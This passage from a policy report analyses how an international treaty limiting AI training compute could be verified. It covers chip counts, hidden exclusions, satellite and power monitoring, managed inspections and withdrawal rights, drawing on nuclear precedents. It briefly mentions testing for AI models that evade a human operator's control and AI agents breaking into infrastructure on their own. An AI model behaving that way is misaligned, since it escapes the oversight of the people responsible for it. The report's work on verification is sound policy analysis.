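The paper concludes that every implementation problem the team identified has a plausible solution, but it expects hosts to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial research, construction and adversarial testing have been done. Nobody has yet built a system that could meet a government's demand for complete accounting.

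### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted the kind of treaty such a system would serve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

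The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report it in advance, with its code and data, and inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train models that already existed when the treaty took effect.

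The main limit is a tenth of the European threshold and below what some existing models required, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is low because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount required. The proposal cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and it would restrict research on such algorithms as well.

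A limit this low requires close control of chips. The draft measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on the Nvidia H100's peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. With efficient software and less precise arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small group of unmonitored chips could therefore do a little unreported training, but a forbidden run would be very slow.

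Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move the smaller ones into declared facilities and hand over a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. The coalition's technical body would need 14 days' notice before chips moved, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction. The body would monitor new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. If it could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

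Inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated computations would then show how the chips were being used. The inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which would let the chips run existing models but make large training runs impractical with current methods. If the body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Sensitive sites could have less intrusive checks but would still be included in the accounting.

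Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary submission of chips could replace these duties, because some owners would refuse and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Monitoring only new chips would not be enough either, even if they soon far outnumber the old ones, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". A hidden cluster of a given size can train the same model whether it holds half of the country's chips or one percent of them.

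The authors concede that governments are not ready to accept such a treaty. Their timetable is ambitious. On the first day, authorities would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would find those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and spend up to two years on the rest. The timetable depends on months of preparation, cooperative national authorities, and the authors' judgement of what each search method can find.

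### What a 5 percent exclusion could do

Suppose a country has two million H100-equivalents and keeps 5 percent of them, or 100,000, at excluded sites. Suppose also that they achieve 40 percent of peak speed. Together they would perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The country could open 95 percent of its chips to inspectors and use the other 5 percent to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold, in about 146 days. With 10,000 excluded chips, the same run would take about four years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

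The lower the limit, the smaller the exclusion that can defeat it:

| Unexamined chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 146 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 400 years |

To be sure that no run completed within a year had exceeded 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the verifier could leave up to about 40,000 chips unexamined, or 2 percent of the stock. Under MIRI's limit, it could leave only about 80, or 0.004 percent.

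All the inputs are assumptions, and some matter more than others:

- The stock of two million is illustrative and does not describe any particular country. It is about a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide. If the stock doubled while the excluded share stayed at 5 percent, the 146 days would shrink to 73.
- The speed could be higher. Scher and colleagues assume arithmetic at half the precision, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and 50 percent utilisation. On those figures the run would take about 58 days.
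- The excluded chips must be able to work together. If slow connections or competing military work left only half of them available, the run would take 293 days.
- The size of the run is also illustrative. Smaller runs can still produce important models, such as the two Chinese ones that Unemployment Labs examined, which 100,000 H100-equivalents could easily have trained.

Better algorithms would also make small exclusions matter more. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would require about 5.6 × 10^25 in two years. The 10,000 excluded chips could then train it in about 163 days instead of four years.

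### When an exclusion matters less

The calculation is an argument against large exclusions, but not against every exclusion. If the country's excluded sites held only 10,000 chips in total, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 3.1 × 10^26 on MIRI's faster assumptions. A verifier who was sure of that chip count could therefore confirm, without knowing anything about the sites' work, that they had not completed a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within the year.

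The cap would have to apply to all excluded sites combined. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each have as much capacity as one site with 100,000, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. A rule that allowed any number of small exclusions would give the host a reason to divide its chips among them.

Somebody would also have to check the total. If the host allowed no visits, the verifier could estimate it by subtraction:

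unexamined chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips counted at open sites

In the example, two million chips minus 1.9 million counted at open sites leaves 100,000. But a small percentage error in the total produces a much larger percentage error in the remainder. If the supply records were accurate to within 2 percent, or 40,000 chips, the remainder could be from 60,000 to 140,000. The forbidden run would take 244 days at the lower figure and 104 at the higher. To confirm a cap of 10,000 excluded chips, a verifier would need records accurate to a fraction of one percent.

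A verifier could also estimate the number of chips from the electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100 chips implies that 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts. A host could agree to limit the power connections of its closed sites and let the verifier inspect those connections from outside the fence. The verifier would have to revise the limit as chips became more efficient, and watch for generators inside the fence. If military computing or other machines shared the building, the power limit would overstate the number of AI chips. That error is on the safe side for the verifier, but the host might have to accept a limit too tight for its legitimate work.

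Complete access would not remove uncertainty either. Suppose the verifier can account for chip time at the open sites only to within 5 percent. Across 1.9 million chips, that margin is equivalent to 95,000 chips, almost as many as the host has excluded. The host would find this unaccounted chip time much harder to use than the excluded chips, because it would have to hide pieces of one run at many inspected sites. But a verifier this imprecise would gain less from opening the last few sites than the simple argument for complete accounting suggests, and it would have to improve its measurements as well as its access.

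### What outsiders can see

A verifier who cannot enter a site may still learn whether it exists and roughly how large it is. Satellites are the best-known method. Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expect satellites to find sites with more than about 10,000 chips, which usually have recognisable buildings, electrical substations and signs of waste heat. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

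Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the limit. A single site too small for satellites to find reliably would need more than four years to reach a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a few days or weeks. Several such sites working together could also break the higher limit, and satellite images would not show that they were connected.

Baker and colleagues point out that hosts could also try to hide a large data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of building. Each disguise has a drawback; for instance, few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would create more potential informants. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

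Power data can expose some disguised AI data centres. Transmission lines are visible from above, and so is the long construction project needed to bury them. But a large power supply does not prove that a site contains AI chips, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors to smelters to make sure that nobody has converted them into data centres. If the host refused entry, the suspicion of a conversion would remain.

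Supply records can reveal much smaller quantities, because even a secret government programme probably bought its chips from a known manufacturer. The records are weakest where smuggling is common. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even the low end of that range equals the whole excluded stock in the example, and the high end equals half the country's assumed total.

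Location checks could help trace chips after their sale. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use a location tool that already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to company figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). No outsider had checked that number, and Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

Location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose figure Voltgrid News cites from another outlet. Such checks therefore cannot reliably distinguish an open data centre from a closed one nearby. Nvidia's tool also relies on signed reports that only its newer chips support.

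None of these methods shows which computation the chips ran. A satellite image of a 100-megawatt site might convince a verifier that the host could have broken the limit, but the site would look much the same if it were serving customers or simulating weapons. Even detailed power measurements are too coarse to distinguish one forbidden run from several smaller permitted ones. Outside evidence can therefore clear a site only if it is too small to break the limit.

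### When a scheme need not verify a limit

Gradualists can reply that this is the wrong test, because a voluntary scheme may have a purpose other than enforcing a limit. Baker and colleagues support part of this reply, finding that some narrower rules require only one of the four subgoals.

The reply works for promises to do a particular thing. If a company promises customers answers from a certain model, a verifier only has to confirm that this model, rather than a cheaper one, produced them. What the company does at a closed site doesn't matter. A voluntary scheme could also confirm that a declared model passed an agreed safety test, or that a data centre holds the declared number of chips. It could also spread the burden of inspection among competing companies, which was the original purpose of the nuclear offers.

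A small change in the wording of a commitment can make complete accounting necessary again. A verifier could check a state's promise to share access to a named model by confirming that users were receiving it. If the state promised to share its best model, the verifier would also have to know that no better one existed at a closed site. A company can prove that it has published details of three training runs, but proving that it has published details of all its large runs requires a search for any it left out.

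A limit on the number of chips a host may own falls in between. The verifier would not need to know what the chips did, so this limit might suit a host that worries more about exposing its work than its capacity. The verifier would still have to count the chips at closed sites and look for undeclared clusters.

Scher and colleagues also leave room for voluntary steps. They sketch a hypothetical path to their treaty that starts with limited declarations about chips and research. The United States and China would later exchange confidential information every year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. The two countries would test ways to monitor chip use before accepting binding limits. Scher and colleagues therefore accept voluntary declarations before a limit takes effect, but object to relying on them afterwards.

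The reply fails when governments want the scheme to reassure them that a rival is not racing ahead. That reassurance depends on the size of the largest training run anywhere in the rival's territory, whether or not a treaty sets a limit. A clean report on the open sites could even mislead them if the rival had moved its most advanced training to the closed ones.

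## The case against admitting foreign inspectors

Opponents of foreign inspections can accept that visits to a few open sites reveal little about a rival's largest training run. They see this as a reason to admit no inspectors at all. The host gives away information as soon as inspectors arrive, while the assurance it gets in return depends on which sites its rival has withheld from inspection. Inspections also make it harder for a government to act unobserved, for example by moving chips from commercial to military work in a crisis.

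### R Street's objection to verifiable metrics

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the argument about freedom of action a week before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warns that the finance officials leading the American side might agree to "binding commitments, and verifiable metrics" to have something to show for the summit.

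The warning is based on two earlier treaties. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the others had planned their navies around the treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other countries complied. R Street expects cheating on an AI treaty to be even harder to detect, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage. The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and research that violates a treaty looks the same as research that complies.

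Neither treaty is good evidence against inspections. Japan left the naval system openly, so better verification would not have prevented the harm that R Street describes. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so the Soviet programme shows the danger of a ban that nobody checks. R Street also overlooks chips, which a verifier can count much as naval officers counted ships. Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, as tonnage was of a navy's strength.

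A voluntary scheme with no limit on computing would avoid R Street's main objection, since the host would give up none. It would still produce verifiable metrics, and R Street fears that talks will drift towards enforceable limits. An annual count of a country's chips would give negotiators the figure they need to propose a cap. Belfield expects small schemes to grow similarly, but welcomes this. In their recommendations for the think tank IFP, Fist and colleagues want Washington to use the same dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. They point to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

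### Safety in parallel

A government that rejects inspectors can still try to reduce the risks it shares with a rival. MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel action, in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own sake. Sheehan (2026) sets out this approach in detail in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Officials would meet to share information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous AI abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator's control.

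Some of these exchanges would be delicate, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share methods that improve safety much more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He would want even an adversary to adopt that technique. He would not loosen export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety measures, because he doubts that China would do serious safety work if it agreed reluctantly.

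The proposal does not mention inspections and does not need them. Sheehan does not expect the Americans to take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a certain risk, but he thinks detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. An official who had never run such a test would struggle to explain how it works and why it sometimes fails.

Sheehan's approach gives a government evidence of its rival's competence but not of its conduct. After a good meeting, the Americans might be confident that Chinese laboratories know how to test a dangerous model, but still not know how many chips those laboratories use or how large their next training run will be. The approach can therefore replace inspections when the aim is to spread good practice, but not when it is to find out whether a rival is racing ahead. Sheehan treats binding agreements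 as a bonus and admits that the approach may be insufficient.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far stayed close to what Sheehan recommends. Their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed a new dialogue after the May 2026 summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses leaves any such discussion vulnerable to disputes about access, verification and security.

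In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It did not define an incident. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome similarly, according to The Straits Times. The reported terms include no declarations, inspections or other checks.

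The recipient of a message sent over an incident channel still has to decide whether to believe it. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. The sender could say that the agents had acted on their own. Computer logs that an outsider could authenticate would make that claim more believable, but nobody has announced an arrangement for sharing them.

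The US and China also planned to share test methods in November, but sharing methods would not give either country the right to test the other's models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),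 the Chinese state news agency did not mention military decisions in its account, which said Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Checking training compute would not help, because the same model on the same chips could recommend a target to an officer or send an order to fire straight to a weapon. A verifier would have to examine command software and procedures, which armed forces guard more closely than almost anything in a commercial data centre.

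### Sovereignty

Chinese officials made several statements about AI governance in autumn 2026, but none addressed inspections. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later he said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone. He also backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

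NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and argued that restrictions on AI could serve to hold China back. A government that shares this suspicion would probably see American inspectors as part of the same effort, though this is an inference from remarks about a slowdown.

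American officials have stated the sovereignty objection more openly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither man mentioned inspectors, but an international agency with a right to enter American data centres would be hard to reconcile with either statement.

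These positions make it difficult to find a verifier. Washington would probably resist a UN body, and Beijing would probably resist a team from the United States or its allies. China might not admit UN inspectors either, even though it supports the United Nations as a forum. Chinese researchers have gone further than their government, and several helped write the verification paper by Shih and colleagues.

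### What an inspector could learn

Even if both governments trusted the same agency, secrecy would still be a problem, because the agency's staff could leave with more information than the governments had agreed to share. The table separates what a visitor might notice at a training site from what a verifier needs to know.

| What an inspector could notice | How a rival could use it | Whether a verifier needs it |
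|---|---|---|
| Types and numbers of chips | To estimate the host's capacity, or trace chips sold in breach of export controls | Yes, for any chip count |
| Network layout | To copy a design that keeps thousands of chips busy | Mostly no, apart from links to other sites |
| Guards, locks, cameras and computer security | To plan a theft or an attack | No |
| Size of training runs | To estimate how far ahead the host is | Yes, if the scheme covers the size of runs |
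| Exact timing of training runs | To predict when the next model will appear | Rarely |

An experienced engineer could work out parts of a network design without seeing any documents. Suppose a rack holds 40 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second link, for a total of 16,000 gigabits per second. If the engineer counts only 20 cables of the same speed leaving the rack, the chips can send at most 8,000 gigabits per second to the rest of the hall. The two-to-one ratio shows how much bandwidth between racks the developer considers sufficient, which a competitor might otherwise need expensive experiments to discover.

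American and Chinese hosts would have different secrets to protect. An American company might worry most about designs that a competitor could copy. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would worry about serial numbers, because comparing them with the manufacturer's sales records could show which dealer broke American export law. Given the suspected scale of smuggling, this could seriously hinder even a simple chip count.

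Inspectors can count chips and read power meters without seeing weights or training data, which are worth more than anything in the table. The rule of thumb for estimating training compute also requires only the number of weights and tokens, not their contents. A host would still have reason to keep visitors away from the machines that store its models, because a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

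Verification proposals try to set rules that let outsiders check a host's claims without learning its secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, calls this principle "structured transparency". The parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and the host withholds weights, training and customer data, test questions and unrelated details of its infrastructure. A security service would not be satisfied by inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they could see, so the practical proposals try to hide the secrets or keep inspectors out of the building.

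### Managed access in a data centre

Nuclear inspectors already work under managed access, and a data centre could adapt the practice. Before a visit, staff would cover screens, cable trays and the labels on network equipment. When the inspectors picked a rack at random, a technician would open only the panels needed to read the chips' serial numbers.

The inspectors would leave their phones outside, so they would need a serial number reader that both sides trusted. The host could supply ten identical readers. The inspectors would choose one at random to use in the hall and take the other nine away to dismantle. If the host had tampered with one reader, the inspectors would have a nine-in-ten chance of taking it apart. The host would know that no foreign device had entered the hall.

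Serial numbers need separate protection. If an inspector called an American manufacturer to confirm a number read in Shanghai, the call would reveal where the chip was. The manufacturer could instead give the verifier its complete sales list in advance, so the verifier could look up each number privately. The agreement would also have to forbid the verifier from passing serial numbers to any government, much as the IAEA may not share information from American nuclear sites. A host with smuggled chips would then have to trust the verifier to keep the numbers secret, and might refuse inspection.

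Managed access cannot hide what inspectors are there to verify. If they have agreed with the host to count the chips at a site, the count reveals the host's capacity there. Covering sensitive equipment also shows inspectors where it is.

A verifier could accept a closed room under some compute limits but not under others. If the host refused to open one room but let inspectors confirm that its power supply cannot exceed 2 megawatts, the room could hold about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would need about 146 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only about 15 days to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

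Covering sensitive equipment during inspections is an established practice in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors and operators have standard texts and long experience. Even so, the United States kept the right to refuse entry altogether for national security reasons. No trial with foreign inspectors in an AI data centre is publicly known, so nobody can say how much an expert would learn from a hall full of covered equipment.

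### Instruments in place of people

A host might prefer equipment to inspectors, because a power meter records only electricity use. Amodo lists network taps, power monitors and proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies. To confirm erasure, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden copy of anything else, and checks that the machine can return all of it.

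Software can also produce evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes records that are hard to falsify and chips that attest to what a developer has done. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University writes that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without exposing the model's weights or data. That would suit a Chinese or American host worried about spies, but it would not reveal undeclared runs.

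Permanent instruments can reveal more about timing than a visitor could. A meter that reports every second shows when a training run starts, stops or fails. To hide this, the host could release only monthly totals. A site with 20,000 chips that draws 20 megawatts for 30 days uses 14,400 megawatt-hours, and that figure does not show what day a run began. A monthly total also hides the daily rise and fall in demand that could help the verifier distinguish customer work from training.

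Both sides would also have to trust the instrument. A foreign device wired to an AI cluster's network could contain a hidden transmitter, and one built by the host could send false readings. As with the serial number readers, both sides would need to examine the design and test randomly chosen units before sealing the device in place, and to do so again after every repair or software update.

A government that refuses human inspectors cannot yet get the same assurance from machines. Some of the components exist, but the full systems are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Baker and colleagues, who have much more technical experience, are similarly cautious.

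### A jointly trusted data centre

Recomputation requires a model's weights, unlike counting chips, so the host and the verifier have to agree on whose machines will handle the weights. One answer is a data centre that both trust because both helped to choose, build and guard it. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* says the UN Board's brief includes jointly operated data centres among its techniques for protecting secrets, along with confidential computing and cryptographic protocols.

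The host would send an encrypted sample of a declared training run to the joint centre, where machines would decrypt and recompute it. Only a short answer, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the building, and both sides would then confirm that the machines had erased everything else. The verifier's staff would never see the weights or need to enter the hall where the host trained the model.

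Sending training samples to a separate building for verification protects the layout and security of the host's own sites, but it puts the host's most valuable secret, the model's weights, in a building that foreigners helped to equip. Sending a smaller sample does not solve the problem, because even a few minutes of training begin with a complete set of the weights at that stage. The host could offer only samples from early in the run, when the weights are worth less, but the verifier would then learn nothing about the later stages.

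The parties could place the centre on the host's territory, much as the IAEA can examine especially sensitive American drawings without taking copies abroad. The host's guards could then stop anyone from carrying equipment away. But the verifier would worry that the host might tamper with the machines between visits.

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, but others would require major investment in new infrastructure for verification. A joint centre would probably need such investment even if it used ordinary chips, because both sides would have to examine the building and everything in it.

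### Military sites and lighter access

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres off military bases, which would protect secrets unrelated to AI. This requires planning and money but no new technology.

Separating sensitive computing from inspected sites would be less useful where the AI work is itself secret. A cluster that analyses intelligence remains sensitive in its own building, and moving it there reveals to a rival that the building matters. Separation would also reduce a government's freedom to take over commercial clusters at short notice in a war, because inspectors at those sites could notice the change. R Street's worry about constraints on the honest party applies here even without a limit on training.

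For the remaining sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would still count the chips but allow lighter physical checks. Inspectors might, for example, count chips arriving at the gate and check the power connection from outside the fence, without entering the halls. This would protect the site's network, software and work, but it would disclose how much computing power the armed forces or intelligence agencies had, which some governments would consider secret. The verifier would also learn less about how the chips were used, which would matter most at sites large enough for a frontier training run. The arrangement exists only in a draft treaty that no government has accepted.

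## What a right of withdrawal does to credibility

A government that worries about what inspectors might learn has less to fear if it can send them home, so a right to withdraw may persuade a reluctant host to join. The right also limits how long anyone can rely on the verifier's findings, because a clean report in June is little evidence of compliance in December if the host can close the site to inspectors in July.

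### Four kinds of exit

A host can remove a site from the eligible list, as the United States may do at any time under its nuclear agreement. Inspectors may then no longer enter, but the building and its chips remain. The verifier still has the address and the last chip count, so it can keep watching from outside.

A host can also move chips out of a site that stays on the list. Inspectors keep visiting and find a correct but shorter declaration. The verifier loses track of the moved chips unless the host has to say where they went. Suppose a host has 100,000 chips at closed sites, enough to complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in 146 days. Moving in another 40,000 would shorten the run to about 104 days.

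A host that leaves the scheme altogether ends every inspection and no longer has to declare new sites.

Finally, a host can weaken its own commitment by rewriting it. This mostly concerns companies, which often write the safety rules they promise to follow. The auditors keep their access, but an auditor who checks the company against the new, easier rules can truthfully report full compliance.

Governments have also stopped inspections without formally leaving anything, as Iran and Russia have both done.

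### Copying a model to a closed site

Inspectors can measure the shortfall if a host removes a tonne of plutonium from a store, but a host that copies an AI model leaves no shortfall because the original stays in place.

A host could use this to get around a limit on training. Suppose it has promised to keep every model below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It trains one openly with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors correctly confirm that the run was within the limit. The host then copies the weights to a closed site with 100,000 chips and continues training. The model reaches the limit after another 1 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 29 days at that site instead of the 146 days needed to train from scratch.

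Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests that inspectors could make sure nobody carries weights out of a data centre on thumb drives. This would be hard to apply to the host, which owns the model and has good reasons to keep backups elsewhere. A one-terabyte model would take roughly 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The verifier could ask the host to limit the connection to 10 megabits per second, so that sending a copy would take more than nine days. A training-only site might manage with that, but one that serves customers probably could not.

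### Why hosts want a way out

The NPT's withdrawal clause comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, explain the clause's history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The American delegation in 1963 thought a right to withdraw was important for winning the Senate's consent, because senators might want to resume testing if China, which was not expected to join, tested a bomb. China tested one in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty. A host may therefore need a right to withdraw before it will join, even if it never uses that right.

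AI hosts could have similar worries. A government might open its commercial data centres in peacetime but want to use them for military work in a war. A company might accept a limit as long as its competitors did the same.

A host planning to break the rules also wants an easy exit, especially when inspectors are about to find something. During the NPT negotiations, Egypt argued that a state should be free to leave only if others had broken the treaty or were supplying nuclear weapons, rather than at its own discretion. Brazil wanted to add more grounds for leaving but found little support.

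The final text, a compromise, lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were. The state makes the decision itself, but Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the negotiators required notice to the Security Council so that it could judge the reasons and respond if the withdrawal threatened peace.

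### Illustration 1: how much warning an exit gives

In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to build a weapon once it had decided to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year, which would leave time to negotiate in a crisis. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months for some dangerous activities and hours or less for others, but says nobody knows yet.

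For a large training run, the time can be estimated from the number of chips. Suppose a host keeps all its chips at inspected sites, then leaves the scheme and starts a forbidden run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the same day. Other governments have at most the length of the run in which to respond:

| Chips available | Warning with no notice | Warning with 90 days' notice and continued inspections |
|---|---|---|
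| 100,000 | 146 days | 236 days |
| 400,000 | 37 days | 127 days |

The extra 90 days depend on the inspectors staying. If the host expelled them on the day it gave notice, it could start the run at once and, with 400,000 chips, finish 53 days before its withdrawal took effect. A host with enough chips at closed sites could start the run without withdrawing, so nobody would get the warning that a withdrawal notice gives.

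Better algorithms would also shorten the warning. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, a host with 100,000 chips could train an equivalent model a year later in about 49 days, and the 90 days of notice would then make up most of the warning.

### Illustration 2: what an exit signals

An exit can be a warning only if honest hosts seldom leave. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hosts leave to break the rules, and that 10 percent of the other 990, or 99 hosts, leave for ordinary reasons such as cost or a change of government. Of the 109 exits, only 10, or about 9 percent, would then be by hosts that meant to break the rules.

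If only 1 percent of the other hosts leave for ordinary reasons, there are about 10 ordinary exits, and an exit indicates a violation about 50 percent of the time. In general, if a share v of hosts leaves to break the rules and a share r of the rest leaves for ordinary reasons:

chance that an exit indicates a violation = v ÷ (v + r × (1 − v))

These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because so few states have ever left comparable schemes. The example still shows why checking a host's reasons for leaving would help. Suppose the verifier could confirm an innocent explanation for 90 of the 99 ordinary exits, for instance by visiting a data centre that the owner said it had closed. Then 10 of the 19 unexplained exits, or about 53 percent, would be violations. This assumes that no violator could fake such an explanation.

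A verifier that treated every exit as a likely violation would be wrong 91 percent of the time in the first case. It would also discourage honest hosts from joining, since they could not leave later without coming under suspicion.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA safeguards until 1992. Inspectors then found discrepancies suggesting that it had not declared all its plutonium, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The inspectors asked to visit more sites nearby, and North Korea refused. When the IAEA's Board backed the inspectors, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

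North Korea's next attempt to withdraw was much faster. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December 2002, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* explains that North Korea claimed to have already served the rest of the three months' notice in 1993.

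Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, quoted in the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, kept the agreement in force only while the country was a party to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, the IAEA lost its right to inspect at the same time.

To justify withdrawing in 1993, North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the supposed bias of IAEA inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev consider both reasons inadequate. Such exercises were routine, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The Security Council nevertheless did not act to stop the withdrawal in 1993 or 2003. China would not support an order in 1993, and both China and Russia insisted on negotiations in 2003.

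North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than three years after the inspectors left. Other governments therefore had far more warning than in any of the AI examples above, but could not agree on an effective response. The case also supports the fear that hosts withdraw when inspections begin to matter, since North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal soon after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium.

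### Iran and New START

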